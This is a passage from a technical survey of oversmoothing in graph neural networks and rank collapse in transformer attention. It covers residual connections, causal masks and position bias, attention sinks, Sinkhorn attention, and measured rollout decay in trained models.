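The upper bound for attention therefore never guarantees faster convergence than the known rate for GCNs. Wu and colleagues conclude that attention may keep nodes distinct for longer. But ρ′ describes the slowest possible sequence of attention matrices rather than the one a network computes.

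Attention can slow oversmoothing or accelerate it, depending on the weights it learns, as the three-node line shows. If nodes 1 and 3 each give themselves a weight of 0.9 and node 2 a weight of 0.1, each layer multiplies the difference between their values by 0.9, compared with 0.5 for the random-walk GCN. If they swap the two weights, the factor is 0.1.

Wu and colleagues trained a single-head GAT and a random-walk GCN, each with 128 layers and 32 hidden dimensions, on six datasets. Three were citation networks with 2,708 to 19,717 nodes, in which linked papers tend to belong to the same class. The other three, Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin, had at most 251 nodes, and their links often connect nodes of different classes. Over ten runs with each of five activations, node deviation fell exponentially in both networks, but more slowly in the GAT. They also ran the test on Flickr, a graph of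 89,250 nodes.

These measurements probably describe networks close to their random starting point, which limits what can be concluded from them about learned attention. The networks were trained for 1,000 epochs with the Adam optimiser and a learning rate of 0.00001. Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate per update. With one update per epoch, as is usual for such small graphs, a weight could move by only about 0.01, which is small compared with the Glorot initialisation range of ±0.31.

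The deviation was also measured in absolute terms, so it falls when all vectors shrink. For values spread evenly around zero, ReLU halves the average square, while a leaky ReLU with slope 0.8 reduces it by only 18%. GELU roughly halves small values, so their squares fall by about a factor of four. From shrinkage alone, we would expect decay to be fastest with GELU and second fastest with ReLU. Wu and colleagues did find that ReLU ranked second, which they attributed to differences in joint spectral radius between activations.

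### Vanishing vectors and rank collapse

Roth and Liebig (2023), in *Rank Collapse Causes Over-Smoothing and Over-Correlation in Graph Neural Networks*, tested for shrinkage directly by running three networks with random weights, including a GCN and a GAT, on the citation network Cora. The Dirichlet energy fell towards zero along with the overall size of the vectors. When they doubled the weights, neither went to zero.

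They conclude that smoothness must be measured after dividing X by its size. As in transformers, absolute and relative differences can move in opposite directions. If W multiplies every vector by 3 in the three-node line, the difference between the end nodes grows by a factor of 1.5 per layer but halves relative to the common part. This growth is consistent with Oono and Suzuki's bound because sλ = 1.5.

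For a fixed averaging matrix M and no activations, the weights can't generally change this. Write X as a sum of terms v_i c_iᵀ, where each v_i is an eigenvector of M with eigenvalue λ_i. After L layers, each term has become

λ_i^L v_i (c_iᵀ W^(1) … W^(L))

Every term passes through the same weights, so the term with the largest eigenvalue dominates unless the weights suppress its c_i. Roth and Liebig show that X, divided by its norm, approaches this dominant term with probability tending to one.

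The dominant eigenvector need not be smooth. If a network allows negative edge weights, the nodes may end up with very different values. But if one eigenvalue dominates, all columns of X still become multiples of the same vector, so X approaches rank one. Roth and Liebig therefore treat rank collapse as the underlying problem and oversmoothing as the special case in which that vector is smooth.

They extend the result to attention, where the dominant vector is constant, and replace the bound on the weights with a direct assumption that every edge has weight at least ε. This removes the problem of vanishing vectors, but the extension covers only networks without activations, and without the bound on the weights, such an ε is not guaranteed to exist.

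Roth and Liebig propose adding several averaging matrices, each with its own weights, as in P_1XW_1 + P_2XW_2. They argue that this helps ordinary attention heads little because they all preserve the constant vector. But two heads with opposite weights, W and −W, compute (P_1 − P_2)XW, which removes the constant part of X. A skip connection can do the same, since it is equivalent to a head with P_2 = I.

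Training did not seem to use this option well. Roth and Liebig trained networks with eight layers and 32 features on nine datasets, ten times each. With two unrestricted averaging matrices, the networks fitted the training data almost perfectly within 250 steps. With two softmax matrices, training was slower and less stable, and it usually ended with a higher loss. Both kinds of network learned the edge weights directly instead of computing them from node vectors, so the comparison is only a rough indication of how a GAT would train.

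### Is averaging to blame?

Park and colleagues argue that many studies mistook vanishing vectors for oversmoothing. They measured node similarity in GCNs and GATs with 128 layers. When they removed averaging, which left ordinary MLPs, the measures fell almost as fast as in the complete networks. The measures fell much more slowly when they kept only the averaging. Park and colleagues conclude that averaging has only a marginal effect and that weights and activations push the vectors towards zero.

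When node vectors shrink toward zero, their common part shrinks along with their differences. This shrinkage can account for most of the fall in an absolute measure of oversmoothing, even when averaging does most to reduce the relative differences between nodes. The theory also predicts slow decay from averaging alone on a graph with λ close to 1. *Measuring Over-smoothing beyond Dirichlet energy* (2025) ties the decay rate to the spectral gap, which is small for graphs whose parts are poorly connected. Using measures that capture finer variation than Dirichlet energy does, it also finds oversmoothing in attention-based networks.

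In another experiment, Park and colleagues gave all nodes of a graph the same input vector, so the nodes were completely smooth from the start. Across five datasets, GCNs still reached at least 91.3% of their usual accuracy, while GATs and MLPs could not recover.

The row sums explain the difference. In the three-node line, if every node starts with the value 1, a GCN layer changes the values to about 0.91, 1.15 and 0.91 before applying its weights. The values now reflect how many neighbours each node has, and later layers can use this information. In a GAT, the attention weights sum to one for each node, so three identical nodes remain identical in every layer. Complete oversmoothing is therefore irreversible in a GAT, though the experiment doesn't show how quickly a trained GAT would reach it.

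### Residual connections and normalisation

Several remedies keep nodes distinct. Scholkemper, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Connections and Normalization Can Provably Prevent Oversmoothing in GNNs*, study connections that return to the original input instead of the previous layer:

X^(l+1) = (1 − α)MX^(l)W_1 + αX^(0)W_2

Here M is the averaging matrix and α is the share given to the input. In the three-node line, let α = 0.1 and let both weight matrices be the identity. Each layer then changes the difference d between the end nodes to 0.45d + 0.1d_0, where d_0 is its initial value. As depth increases, d approaches (0.1/0.55)d_0, or about 18% of d_0. Without the connection to the input, it would approach zero.

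Scholkemper and colleagues prove that, with random weights, the deviation stays above some positive number with high probability. They also show that the outputs such a network can produce are exactly those whose columns are combinations of the input's columns and of those columns after repeated averaging. If all nodes start with the same vector, the connection doesn't help much, because there are no initial differences to restore.

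Batch normalisation subtracts each coordinate's mean over all nodes and rescales the result to a fixed length. If that length is 1, the deviation of a network with k coordinates is exactly √k after every layer, so the measure used by Wu and colleagues can't go to zero. Scholkemper and colleagues show that with random weights, the columns converge to the space spanned by k leading eigenvectors, so the differences between nodes don't all line up along one direction. They also warn that subtracting the mean can remove useful information about the graph, and propose a version that learns how much to subtract.

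These theorems assume a fixed, symmetric averaging matrix, random weights and no activations, so they do not directly cover attention. In *Residual connections provably mitigate oversmoothing in graph neural networks*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) use a normalised measure to avoid the problem of vanishing vectors. Their proof relies on the multiplicative ergodic theorem, which describes the growth rates of long products of random matrices. They show that, for several families of random weights, residual connections slow or prevent the convergence of nodes.

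The remedies also work in practice. Park and colleagues trained GCNs with skip connections and batch normalisation on eight datasets, with up to 1,024 layers on the smaller ones. Accuracy stayed stable as depth increased, and on Squirrel, Chameleon and ogbn-arxiv the deeper networks did better than shallow ones.

### Whether oversmoothing explains poor deep networks

If oversmoothing were the main reason deep graph networks do badly, preventing it should make depth useful. Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer (2026), in *Position*, tested this with a plain GCN and three networks designed to prevent oversmoothing. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, on five datasets for one of these three, GCNII, which uses connections to the original input.

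| Dataset | GCN, 2 layers | GCN, 64 layers | GCNII, 2 layers | GCNII, 64 layers | GCNII, best depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 77.1 | 31.9 | 76.3 | 76.3 | 76.3 (2 and 64 layers) |
| CiteSeer | 75.5 | 18.1 | 76.0 | 77.6 | 77.6 (64 layers) |
| PubMed | 87.7 | 40.5 | 88.3 | 88.6 | 88.6 (64 layers) |
| Roman-empire | 41.5 | 14.6 | 56.9 | 58.0 | 65.1 (4 layers) |
| ogbn-arxiv | 55.7 | 7.0 | 58.2 | 56.2 | 58.5 (4 layers) |

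GCNII avoids the large losses of the deep GCN, but adding 62 layers improves it by at most 1.6 percentage points. Kormann and colleagues suggest that most of these tasks depend on nearby nodes, so more distant nodes add little useful information. They recommend measuring how far relevant information extends in a dataset before building deeper networks. For tasks that do need distant nodes, they suggest adding edges or using graph transformers, in which any node can attend to any other.

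The results fit that explanation, but they don't rule out oversmoothing as a cause of the plain GCN's drop in accuracy. GCNII's connections also make a network easier to train, so its success doesn't show whether oversmoothing or vanishing gradients caused the drop. According to *Towards Understanding and Avoiding Limitations of Convolutions on Graphs* (2026), the accuracy of deep GCNs on Cora falls on training data as well as test data. This rules out overfitting as the main cause, but either oversmoothing or vanishing gradients could explain it.

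Differences can also become tiny without making classification impossible. A classifier can separate two classes on opposite sides of a boundary, however close they are, as long as the numbers are precise enough and the differences within each class are smaller still. Some averaging helps, because it removes noise within a class before it merges the classes. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica, in *Oversmoothing, Oversquashing, Heterophily, Long-Range, and more* (2025), list 30 papers that attribute poor performance to oversmoothing. According to Kormann and colleagues, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica think researchers should instead study whether the classes remain separable.

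Others still see a limit that better training can't remove. *Stability-Shaped Deep Graph Learning* (2026) argues that the difficulty is not only one of optimisation and proposes networks that preserve or amplify selected differences between nodes. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that preventing the decay of these differences is necessary for a useful deep network but not sufficient.

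## What the identical rows look like under masks and other constraints, 2022–2026

The common row v of a collapsed product gives the weight on each input token. In the recurring 3 × 3 example it is (2/7, 3/7, 2/7), but other matrices spread the weight evenly or put all of it on one token. Some constraints on the attention matrices determine v regardless of the text.

### Columns that sum to one

A doubly stochastic matrix is a row-stochastic matrix whose columns also sum to one, so **1**ᵀA = **1**ᵀ. If B and C are doubly stochastic, their product also meets the column condition, because **1**ᵀBC = **1**ᵀC = **1**ᵀ. If a product of such matrices equals **1**vᵀ, adding up its n rows gives nvᵀ = **1**ᵀ, so every entry of v is 1/n.

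Even before the rows agree, the average row of the rollout is uniform if every attention matrix A is doubly stochastic. Each ½(I + A) is then doubly stochastic too, and so is their product, the rollout. The average row therefore favours no input token at any depth. The rollout contains information only in the differences between its rows, which shrink with depth.

If the columns don't sum to one, v generally depends on the weights in every layer. In the 3 × 3 example, token 2's column sums to 1.2 and the other two columns each sum to 0.9, and token 2 ends up with the largest share.

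### The causal mask

Under a causal mask, which hides later tokens, the first row of every attention matrix is (1, 0, …, 0), and so is the first row of every product. So if all rows of the product become identical, they become (1, 0, …, 0). In the random walk from output to input, the walker never moves to a later position, and once it reaches the first token it stays there.

Suppose three tokens attend uniformly to everything the mask allows. The attention matrix has the rows

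(1, 0, 0)
(½, ½, 0)
(⅓, ⅓, ⅓)

The table shows what happens to row 3 when every layer has this matrix. By the earlier formula for masked matrices, κ is one minus the smallest weight on the first token, which here is always in row 3.

| Layers | Row 3 of the product | κ | Product of the layers' κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 2 | (0.611, 0.278, 0.111) | 0.389 | 0.444 |
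| 4 | (0.887, 0.100, 0.012) | 0.113 | 0.198 |
| 8 | (0.992, 0.008, 0.000) | 0.008 | 0.039 |

In the long run κ halves at every layer, because the eigenvalues of a triangular matrix are its diagonal entries, here 1, ½ and ⅓.

Longer texts delay this collapse only slightly. From position i, the walker jumps to each of the positions 1 to i with equal probability, so its expected distance from the first token halves with each layer. The probability that it has not yet arrived can't exceed this expected distance, so κ is at most (n − 1)/2^L after L layers. For 1,025 tokens, κ falls below 0.001 within 20 layers. With rollout's half-identity, the expected distance is multiplied by ¾ at each layer, and the same calculation gives 49 layers.

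In pure attention, every output would then be the first token's vector multiplied by the value matrices. Many language models begin every text with the same start-of-text marker, so a fully collapsed stack would give the same output for every text.

### Which masks lead to collapse

In a 2024 study, Wu and colleagues represent a mask as a directed graph, with an edge from token j to token i if i may attend to j. They call a token a centre if its content can reach every other token, directly or through intermediaries. They prove that pure attention collapses exponentially if the graph has at least one centre. Liu, Morse and colleagues called such graphs "rooted" in work on consensus.

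The theorem assumes that every token may attend to itself, that the query and key matrices are bounded, and that the products of the value matrices are too. As in the proof for graph networks, every permitted attention weight is then at least some fixed ε > 0. Let r be the radius of the graph, the number of steps that the best-placed centre needs to reach the most distant token. After L layers, the token deviation is at most

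C(1 − ε^r)^(L/r)

for some constant C. The reason is that, within r layers, every token gives the centre at least ε^r of its weight, so any two rows overlap by at least that much.

The table gives the radius for four masks on n tokens. In the sliding window, each token attends to itself and to the w − 1 tokens before it. In the prefix mask, the first K tokens all attend to one another, and each later token attends to itself and to every token before it.

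| Mask | Centres | Radius | Common row v |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All tokens | 1 | Positive weight on every token |
| Causal | First token | 1 | All weight on the first token |
| Causal sliding window | First token | (n − 1)/(w − 1), rounded up | All weight on the first token |
| Prefix | First K tokens | 1 | All weight on the first K tokens |

A narrow window has a large radius, so its upper bound falls slowly, and Wu and colleagues conclude from this that local attention slows collapse. The upper bound alone can't prove this, but the random walk supports it. With uniform attention in a window of 33 tokens, the walker moves back 16 positions per layer on average, so it needs about 64 layers to cross 1,024 positions. Without the window, its expected distance from the first token falls to one position after ten layers.

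Attention that concentrates on a few tokens has a smaller ε and therefore a slower guaranteed rate. Dividing the scores by a larger constant has the opposite effect, because it makes the weights more even.

Wu and colleagues cite a result that certain masked transformers can approximate every sequence-to-sequence function, but only if they have at least as many layers as the longest distance between two tokens in the graph. The masks that best delay collapse therefore need the most layers to connect distant tokens.

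Their rate is exponential, not doubly exponential, because the cubic argument of Dong and colleagues works only if every token can attend to every other.

### From masks to position bias

A mask that sends all weight to the first token might make a language model favour the beginning of its input. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, studied this possibility for stacks of pure attention. They show that, with a causal mask and the same bounds on the weights, the share of token j in any output is at most

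C(1 − (j − 1)ε)^t

after t + 1 layers. The proof goes one layer at a time. Every token from position j onwards gives at least (j − 1)ε of its attention to the tokens before j, and no walk from those tokens can return to j. Each layer therefore removes at least that share of the remaining weight. The guaranteed loss is greatest for the latest tokens.

For the prefix mask, Wu and colleagues prove that each of the K prefix tokens keeps a share above some positive number. The common row still depends on the attention weights, but only within the prefix.

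Position encodings, which give a transformer information about the order of its tokens, can work against the drift to the start. A decay mask, as used in the ALiBi method, subtracts m(i − j) from the score between tokens i and j, so attention falls by a factor of e^(−m) for each token of distance. A path through several layers that moves back x positions in total has a weight of about e^(−mx), however it divides the distance into steps. But many paths cover a long distance and only one covers none. Multiplying the number of paths by their weight gives

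(t + x choose x) e^(−mx)

for t + 1 layers, which is largest near x = t/(e^m − 1). With m = 0.8, the value in their experiments, the peak moves back by about 0.8 tokens per layer.

Wu and colleagues prove this formula only up to constant factors, which could shift the peak. If the scores depend only on distance and the text is long enough, the formula is exact apart from a common factor. The walker then moves back 1/(e^m − 1) positions per layer on average. So a strong decay mask keeps the weight near recent tokens in any network of ordinary depth, even though infinitely many layers would still move all of it to the first token.

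Rotary position encoding (RoPE) instead rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. For slowly rotating coordinates, Wu and colleagues derive a much gentler decay with distance, and again argue that depth moves the peak towards the start. But their theorem doesn't establish where this peak is. It assumes that the total rotation over the text is at most half a turn, which keeps the decay factor between two fixed positive numbers, so the theorem's unspecified constants can absorb it.

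Wu and colleagues also trained small attention-only networks on a retrieval task. Each input had eight labelled items followed by a query, and the network had to give the label of an item in the query's class. During training, the answer was equally likely to be at any position. In tests on new classes, they compared accuracy for identical items at different positions. Deeper networks favoured earlier positions more, with every type of position encoding. The decay mask reduced this preference much more than RoPE did.

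Language models often use information in the middle of a long text less reliably than information at either end, a pattern known as "lost in the middle". In these experiments it appeared only when the training answers were at the first or last position. Without position encodings, a causal network trained on such data learned to favour the first position but not the last. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that the mask only favours the start and doesn't work as a general position encoding.

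### Skip connections and the last token

Pure attention doesn't explain why the end of a text should do well. A skip connection provides one mechanism, because it lets the last token keep part of its own content. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) calculates the resulting profile for uniform causal attention. Let x be a token's position as a fraction of the text length, α the attention weight and H the number of layers. For long texts, the last output has the distribution

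(1 − α)^H δ(1 − x) + Σ (H choose r) (1 − α)^(H−r) α^r (ln(1/x))^(r−1)/(r − 1)!

where the sum runs over r from 1 to H. The first term is a spike at the last token, from the path that takes no attention steps. Each attention step multiplies the walker's position by a random fraction between 0 and 1, and the logarithm describes the product of r such fractions.

For 1,000 tokens, 12 layers and α = ½, a token at position 100 has a share of about 0.0008, a token in the middle 0.000036, a token just before the last 0.000003, and the last token about 0.00024. The share is lowest just before the end. A broad preference for recent tokens requires something else that directs attention to them, such as a decay mask.

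In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) analyse this combination for rollout with an attention weight α_l that can differ between layers. They assume that later tokens never give more weight to any opening stretch of the text than earlier tokens do. Under this assumption, each added layer moves the last token's rollout weights towards the start. Smaller attention weights α_l, or position encodings that favour recent tokens, move them towards the end. Together, these effects produce a U-shaped profile for some choices of weights.

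At infinite depth, the rollout collapses onto the first token if the sum of the attention weights, α_1 + α_2 + …, diverges. If the sum is finite, every token keeps a positive share of itself. The reasons are the same as for the earlier conditions on sums of 1 − κ, since each layer moves at least a share εα_l of the weight to the first token and leaves each token at least 1 − (1 − ε)α_l on itself.

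A fixed attention weight, such as rollout's ½, always leads to collapse eventually. Herasimchyk and colleagues don't claim that the weights in real models have a finite sum across layers. With finitely many layers the sum is always finite, so in practice its size matters.

*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) argues that rollout shows how attention routes information but not how much a token affects the prediction. The objection applies to all these profiles, because they leave out the value matrices and the MLPs. When Herasimchyk and colleagues test trained models, they therefore include value and output projections for those with RoPE and compare the results with measured influence.

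### Attention sinks

In trained language models, the first token often attracts much of the attention within a single layer. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. In a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B, almost 80% of the attention goes to the start-of-text marker, according to Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*

Wu and colleagues connect sinks with the centres of the mask. With a sliding window, both are at the first token of the whole text, not at the start of each window. With a prefix mask, both are at all the prefix tokens. But the theorem is about the product of the attention matrices and doesn't require a sink in any one of them. With uniform causal attention, token 1,000 gives the first token only 0.1% of its attention in each layer, yet the product still sends all the weight there.

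Barbero and colleagues propose that models learn sinks because they limit mixing. They bound how strongly a small change in token i can affect token j after L layers. The bound adds up the weights of all paths between the two tokens, including skip connections, and multiplies the sum by a constant for each layer. If most attention goes to the first token, the paths between other tokens have less weight, so a change spreads less. (The bound treats the attention weights as fixed, although a change in a token also alters them.)

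At first sight, this contradicts the theory of stochastic products, in which a sink speeds up collapse. If every token gives the first one a weight of at least s, then κ ≤ 1 − s. Take three tokens with a sink weight of 0.8:

(1, 0, 0)
(0.8, 0.2, 0)
(0.8, 0.1, 0.1)

Here κ is 0.2 after one layer and 0.04 after two, compared with 0.389 after two layers of uniform causal attention. With the half-identity, each layer multiplies κ by 0.6, so after 12 layers the rollout gives 99.8% of token 3's weight to token 1.

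However, the attention weights don't show how large the value vectors are. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) finds that the first token's key and value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. The first token still attracts attention because its keys point in nearly the same direction as the queries.

Suppose token 1's value vector is zero and the other tokens' value vectors equal their own vectors x_2 and x_3. One layer with a skip connection then turns token 3 into

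1.1x_3 + 0.1x_2

so about 92% of the coefficients' total belongs to token 3 itself. With uniform attention and no sink, that share would be 67%. If token 1's value vector stays zero in every layer, it contributes nothing to token 3, even though the rollout assigns it nearly all the weight.

A sink with a longer value vector adds 0.8 times that vector to both tokens 2 and 3, so the difference between them doesn't change. Either way, the rows of the attention matrix become more alike while the tokens exchange less of their content. The skip connection is essential to this. Without it, and with a zero value vector for token 1, token 3 would become 0.1x_3 + 0.1x_2, half of which would come from token 2.

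A head could also avoid mixing by making each token attend to itself, but it would then add that token's value vector. If the tokens instead attend to a sink with a short value vector, the head adds almost nothing. Barbero and colleagues show an example from the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B, where one head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start marker. In the example, the start marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest.

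### Evidence that sinks limit mixing

To test the effect on a whole model, Barbero and colleagues changed "greatest" to "best" in a passage about Shakespeare and measured how far the change spread through Gemma 7B. It spread much further when they removed the start marker, and the attention maps they plotted became smoother. In a separate test with sums of increasing length, the token vectors in the last layer were more dispersed around their mean when the marker was present.

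The results of both tests may be partly due to the model receiving unfamiliar input. In small models that always saw the marker first during training, removing it reduced the share of heads with a sink from 90.8% to 0.05%, but it also raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. A model that predicts this poorly may mix its tokens abnormally for reasons other than the missing sinks. The dispersion test also measures absolute distances, so a single long vector can raise the result, and the first token's vector is often much longer than the others.

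Training runs that vary only the context length avoid the problem of a missing marker. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters this way, each on 5 billion tokens. The models reached similar losses, but sinks were almost absent at 128 tokens and became more common at longer context lengths. This fits the idea that longer texts need more protection against mixing, though it doesn't show that the models would have collapsed without sinks.

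Sinks were also more common in larger models. The table gives the share of heads that put at least 0.8 of their attention on the first token, on average over 170 texts.

| Model | Layers | Heads with a sink |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 78% |

The trend agrees with the prediction that deeper models need stronger sinks, but these models also differ in width and number of heads per layer.

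When Barbero and colleagues trained a model without a start marker, 65% of its heads still formed a sink at whatever token came first. This suggests that the position matters more than the token, as expected if the causal mask determines where a sink can be available to all later tokens.

### Sinkhorn attention

Doubly stochastic attention rules out sinks, because no token can receive more than an average share of the attention. Sander, Ablin and colleagues (2021), in *Sinkformers*, introduced a transformer with this property. It replaces the softmax with Sinkhorn's algorithm:

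1. Take the exponential of every score.
2. Divide each row by its sum.
3. Divide each column by its sum.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the matrix stops changing.

Sinkhorn proved in 1964 that for positive matrices this process leads to a unique doubly stochastic matrix. Applied to the 3 × 3 example, it gives approximately

(0.653, 0.239, 0.109)
(0.239, 0.523, 0.239)
(0.109, 0.239, 0.653)

The common row changes from (2/7, 3/7, 2/7) to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and κ rises from 0.5 to 0.54. The Birkhoff coefficient stays at 5/7 because Sinkhorn's algorithm only rescales rows and columns. So for the same scores, softmax and Sinkhorn's algorithm always give the same Birkhoff bound on how fast differences shrink.

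Sander and colleagues observed that softmax attention moves closer to doubly stochastic during training, and reported better accuracy for their doubly stochastic model on vision and language tasks. Doubly stochastic attention can't carry over to causal language models. With a causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, with weight 1, so its column already sums to 1 and no later token can attend to it. The same then applies to the second token, and so on, which leaves only the identity matrix.

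*Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis* proves that this kind of attention also collapses doubly exponentially in pure attention when the scores are small. With R = res(X), the normalisation cancels every part of the scores except E = RW_QKRᵀ/√d_k. For small E, the attention matrix is approximately

**11**ᵀ/n + UEU/n, where U = I − **11**ᵀ/n

The first term gives all tokens the same output, so the new deviation is of the order of R³, for the same reason as with the softmax. In the spectral norm, which is the most by which a matrix can stretch a vector, the bound for one layer is

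‖res(X′)‖ ≤ λβ/√(n d_k) · ‖res(X)‖³

where λ is at most 1 and β bounds the product of the norms of W_QK and W_V. The proof drops the higher-order terms, so the bound holds only approximately. It can also be tightened. Multiplying by U never stretches a vector, so UEU has at most the norm of E, and the √n in the denominator can become n. The bound by Dong and colleagues uses a different norm, so comparing the two constants doesn't show which kind of attention collapses faster.

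The paper therefore compared softmax and Sinkhorn attention in encoders with 24 layers and four heads, trained separately with each type of attention on news articles and two sets of images. For each number of layers, it sampled 100 paths with one head per layer and multiplied the attention matrices along each path. It then subtracted the best rank-one approximation from each product and measured the size of the remainder relative to the product. The table shows how often the Sinkhorn product was further from rank one than the softmax product, averaged over products of one to eight matrices in the full transformers.

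| Dataset | Paths on which Sinkhorn preserved rank better |
|---|---|
| AG's News | 98.6% |
| Cats and Dogs | 78.8% |
| MNIST | 65.5% |

The advantage was less consistent in the token representations. Sinkhorn attention clearly kept them more distinct on the news articles, but the two methods gave very similar results on both image datasets. When the researchers disabled the skip connections in the trained models, the representations collapsed from the start with either method.

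The difference between the two normalisations disappeared for products of random matrices, so the paper suggests that the advantage may depend on feedback between layers in a trained model.

The shape of v is another possible explanation. A product **1**vᵀ has spectral norm √n‖v‖, which is 1 if v is uniform and √n (about 11 for 128 tokens) if all the weight is on one token. The measure divides by the norm of the product, so with 128 tokens the same remaining difference between rows can look up to 11 times smaller when v is concentrated. Doubly stochastic products always have norm 1, and products of random softmax matrices should have a norm close to 1 if they treat all tokens alike. Some of the measured advantage may therefore reflect where attention is concentrated in the softmax models rather than how much their rows still differ.

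## Rollout measured in trained transformers, 2021–2026

The theorems in the earlier sections cover infinitely many layers or give upper bounds for finitely many. Trained transformers often have 12 or 24 layers, and only measurement can show how far their rollouts have collapsed at that depth. Two 2026 studies computed the Dobrushin coefficient κ(R_L), one for models that read medical tables and one for image models.

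### Tabular models with 3 to 20 layers

Biccari and colleagues trained transformers to predict people's ages from blood tests and other clinical measurements, with each variable as a token. They started with 75 variables for about 16,000 people and removed one variable from every strongly correlated pair, which left 72. Each model had four heads per layer, used no mask, and predicted age from the average of the final token vectors. They trained three models at each of nine depths.

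They then averaged the rollout matrices of everyone in the test set. Let R be this average, r_i its rows and v the mean of those rows. Their theorem, whose upper bound appeared earlier, states for n tokens that

κ(R) ≤ max over i of ‖r_i − v‖₁ ≤ (2(n − 1)/n) κ(R)

The upper bound holds because r_i − v is the average of the n differences r_i − r_k. One of these is zero, and the others have an L1 length of at most 2κ(R). The lower bound holds because if every row is within a distance D of v, no two rows are more than 2D apart. κ(R) is half the largest distance between two rows, so it is at most D. κ therefore measures, to within a factor of two, how far R is from the matrix **1**vᵀ, whose rows are identical.

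The table shows the results for six of the nine depths. R² is the share of the variation in age that the model explains.

| Layers | R² | κ(R) | 2^(−L) | Ratio of κ(R) to 2^(−L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.694 | 0.17 | 0.125 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.698 | 0.047 | 0.031 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 0.687 | 0.012 | 0.0078 | 1.5 |
| 11 | 0.692 | 0.00076 | 0.00049 | 1.6 |
| 15 | 0.686 | 0.000054 | 0.000031 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.689 | 0.0000015 | 0.00000095 | 1.6 |

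Between 3 and 20 layers, κ falls by a factor of about 100,000 while accuracy hardly changes, so the collapse of rollout did not visibly harm these models.

The last column shows that almost all of the decay follows from the weight of ½ that rollout gives to attention by definition. If all tokens in a layer attended identically, κ(R_L) would be about 2^(−L), the weight of the path that skips attention in every layer. The measured values stay within a factor of two of this, and each added layer multiplies κ by 0.504 on average. With a smaller attention weight, κ would have decayed much more slowly in the same models.

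The attention of a single head may vary more between tokens than these figures suggest, because averaging over heads can only lower κ. Biccari and colleagues did not measure κ in untrained models, so their results don't show whether training speeds up or slows down the collapse.

### What training changed

The L1 distance between the common row v and a uniform row was 0.13–0.16 in trained models, compared with 0.018 in untrained ones. With 72 variables, a uniform share is 1.4%, so a distance of 0.15 means that a variable's share differs from uniform by 15% on average, or about 0.2 percentage points. Training thus made some variables weigh moderately more than others.

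The untrained distance barely depends on depth, and from 9 layers onwards the reported mean is the same to six decimal places. The earlier formula for layers with identical rows suggests why. In that case v is ½v_1 + ¼v_2 + ⅛v_3 and so on, where v_l is the attention pattern of layer l, so later layers can hardly change it. (The explanation assumes that untrained models of different depths start with the same early layers.)

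To the extent that the formula also fits the trained models, the first three layers determine about seven eighths of v, even in a model with 20 layers. A variable can then rank high because the early layers attend to it, even if the prediction does not depend on it.

Biccari and colleagues compared the ranking by v with scores from GradientExplainer, a tool that uses gradients to estimate how much each variable contributes to a prediction. The two methods' top six variables overlapped by 50–78% on average, depending on depth, compared with about 8% expected for two random choices of six from 72. Over all 72 variables, however, the rank correlation was close to zero at every depth.

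Random variation between training runs can't easily explain this disagreement. Rollout rankings from different runs had correlations of about 0.65–0.80, and GradientExplainer's rankings were more consistent. The two methods therefore seem to measure different things below the top few variables.

A second dataset, with 18 variables generated by ChatGPT, showed a similar fall in κ. There the two rankings agreed moderately at several depths.

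Biccari and colleagues also prove a limited connection between rollout and contributions to the prediction. Suppose the prediction is βᵀRx plus an error of at most e, where x holds the input variables and R is fixed. If the variables are independent and have mean zero, the average contribution of variable j (its mean absolute Shapley value) is at most

β_max · n v_j · E|x_j| + 2e

where β_max is the largest absolute entry of β and E|x_j| is the average size of the variable. A variable with a small share v_j therefore can't contribute much. But a variable with a large share may contribute nothing, because positive and negative entries of β can cancel.

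### When the layerwise bound is exact

For a single layer, the earlier bound states that κ(½(I + A)) ≤ ½(1 + κ(A)). Rola found the exact condition for equality. Among the pairs of tokens whose attention rows are furthest apart, at least one pair i and j must satisfy

A_ii ≥ A_ji and A_jj ≥ A_ij

In words, each of the two tokens attends to itself at least as much as the other attends to it.

The proof compares the two rows column by column. In column i, they differ by A_ii − A_ji. Rollout halves this difference and adds ½, because only row i of the identity has a 1 in that column. If A_ii − A_ji is positive or zero, the identity increases the distance between the rows by the full ½. If it is negative, the two terms partly cancel. The same argument applies to column j, and the identity adds nothing to the other columns. The proof also works for any attention weight α between 0 and 1.

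The recurring 3 × 3 example meets the condition, since tokens 1 and 3 each give themselves 0.6 and each other 0.1. This matrix does not:

(0.1, 0.1, 0.8)
(0.3, 0.7, 0.0)
(0.2, 0.4, 0.4)

Rows 1 and 2 are the furthest apart, with κ = 0.8, so the bound for ½(I + A) is 0.9. The actual coefficient is 0.8, because token 2 attends to token 1 more than token 1 attends to itself. Rola shows that the bound exceeds the actual coefficient by at most α times the amount by which the two inequalities fail, which here is ½ · 0.2 = 0.1. The two tokens that attend only to each other are the extreme case, with a bound of 1 and an actual coefficient of 0.

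Rola tested each trained model on 512 inputs, using the head-averaged attention matrix from every layer for every input. The image inputs were photographs, and the texts were 128 tokens long. The table gives the share of these matrices that meet the condition, which random matrices meet only 24–30% of the time. "Content tokens" are image patches, words or table columns, and "all tokens" also includes special tokens such as CLS.

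| Model | Type | Content tokens | All tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | Image, trained without labels | 100% | 91.2% |
| DINOv2-B | Image, trained without labels | 99.9% | 83.8% |
| DINOv2-L | Image, trained without labels | 99.98% | 81.9% |
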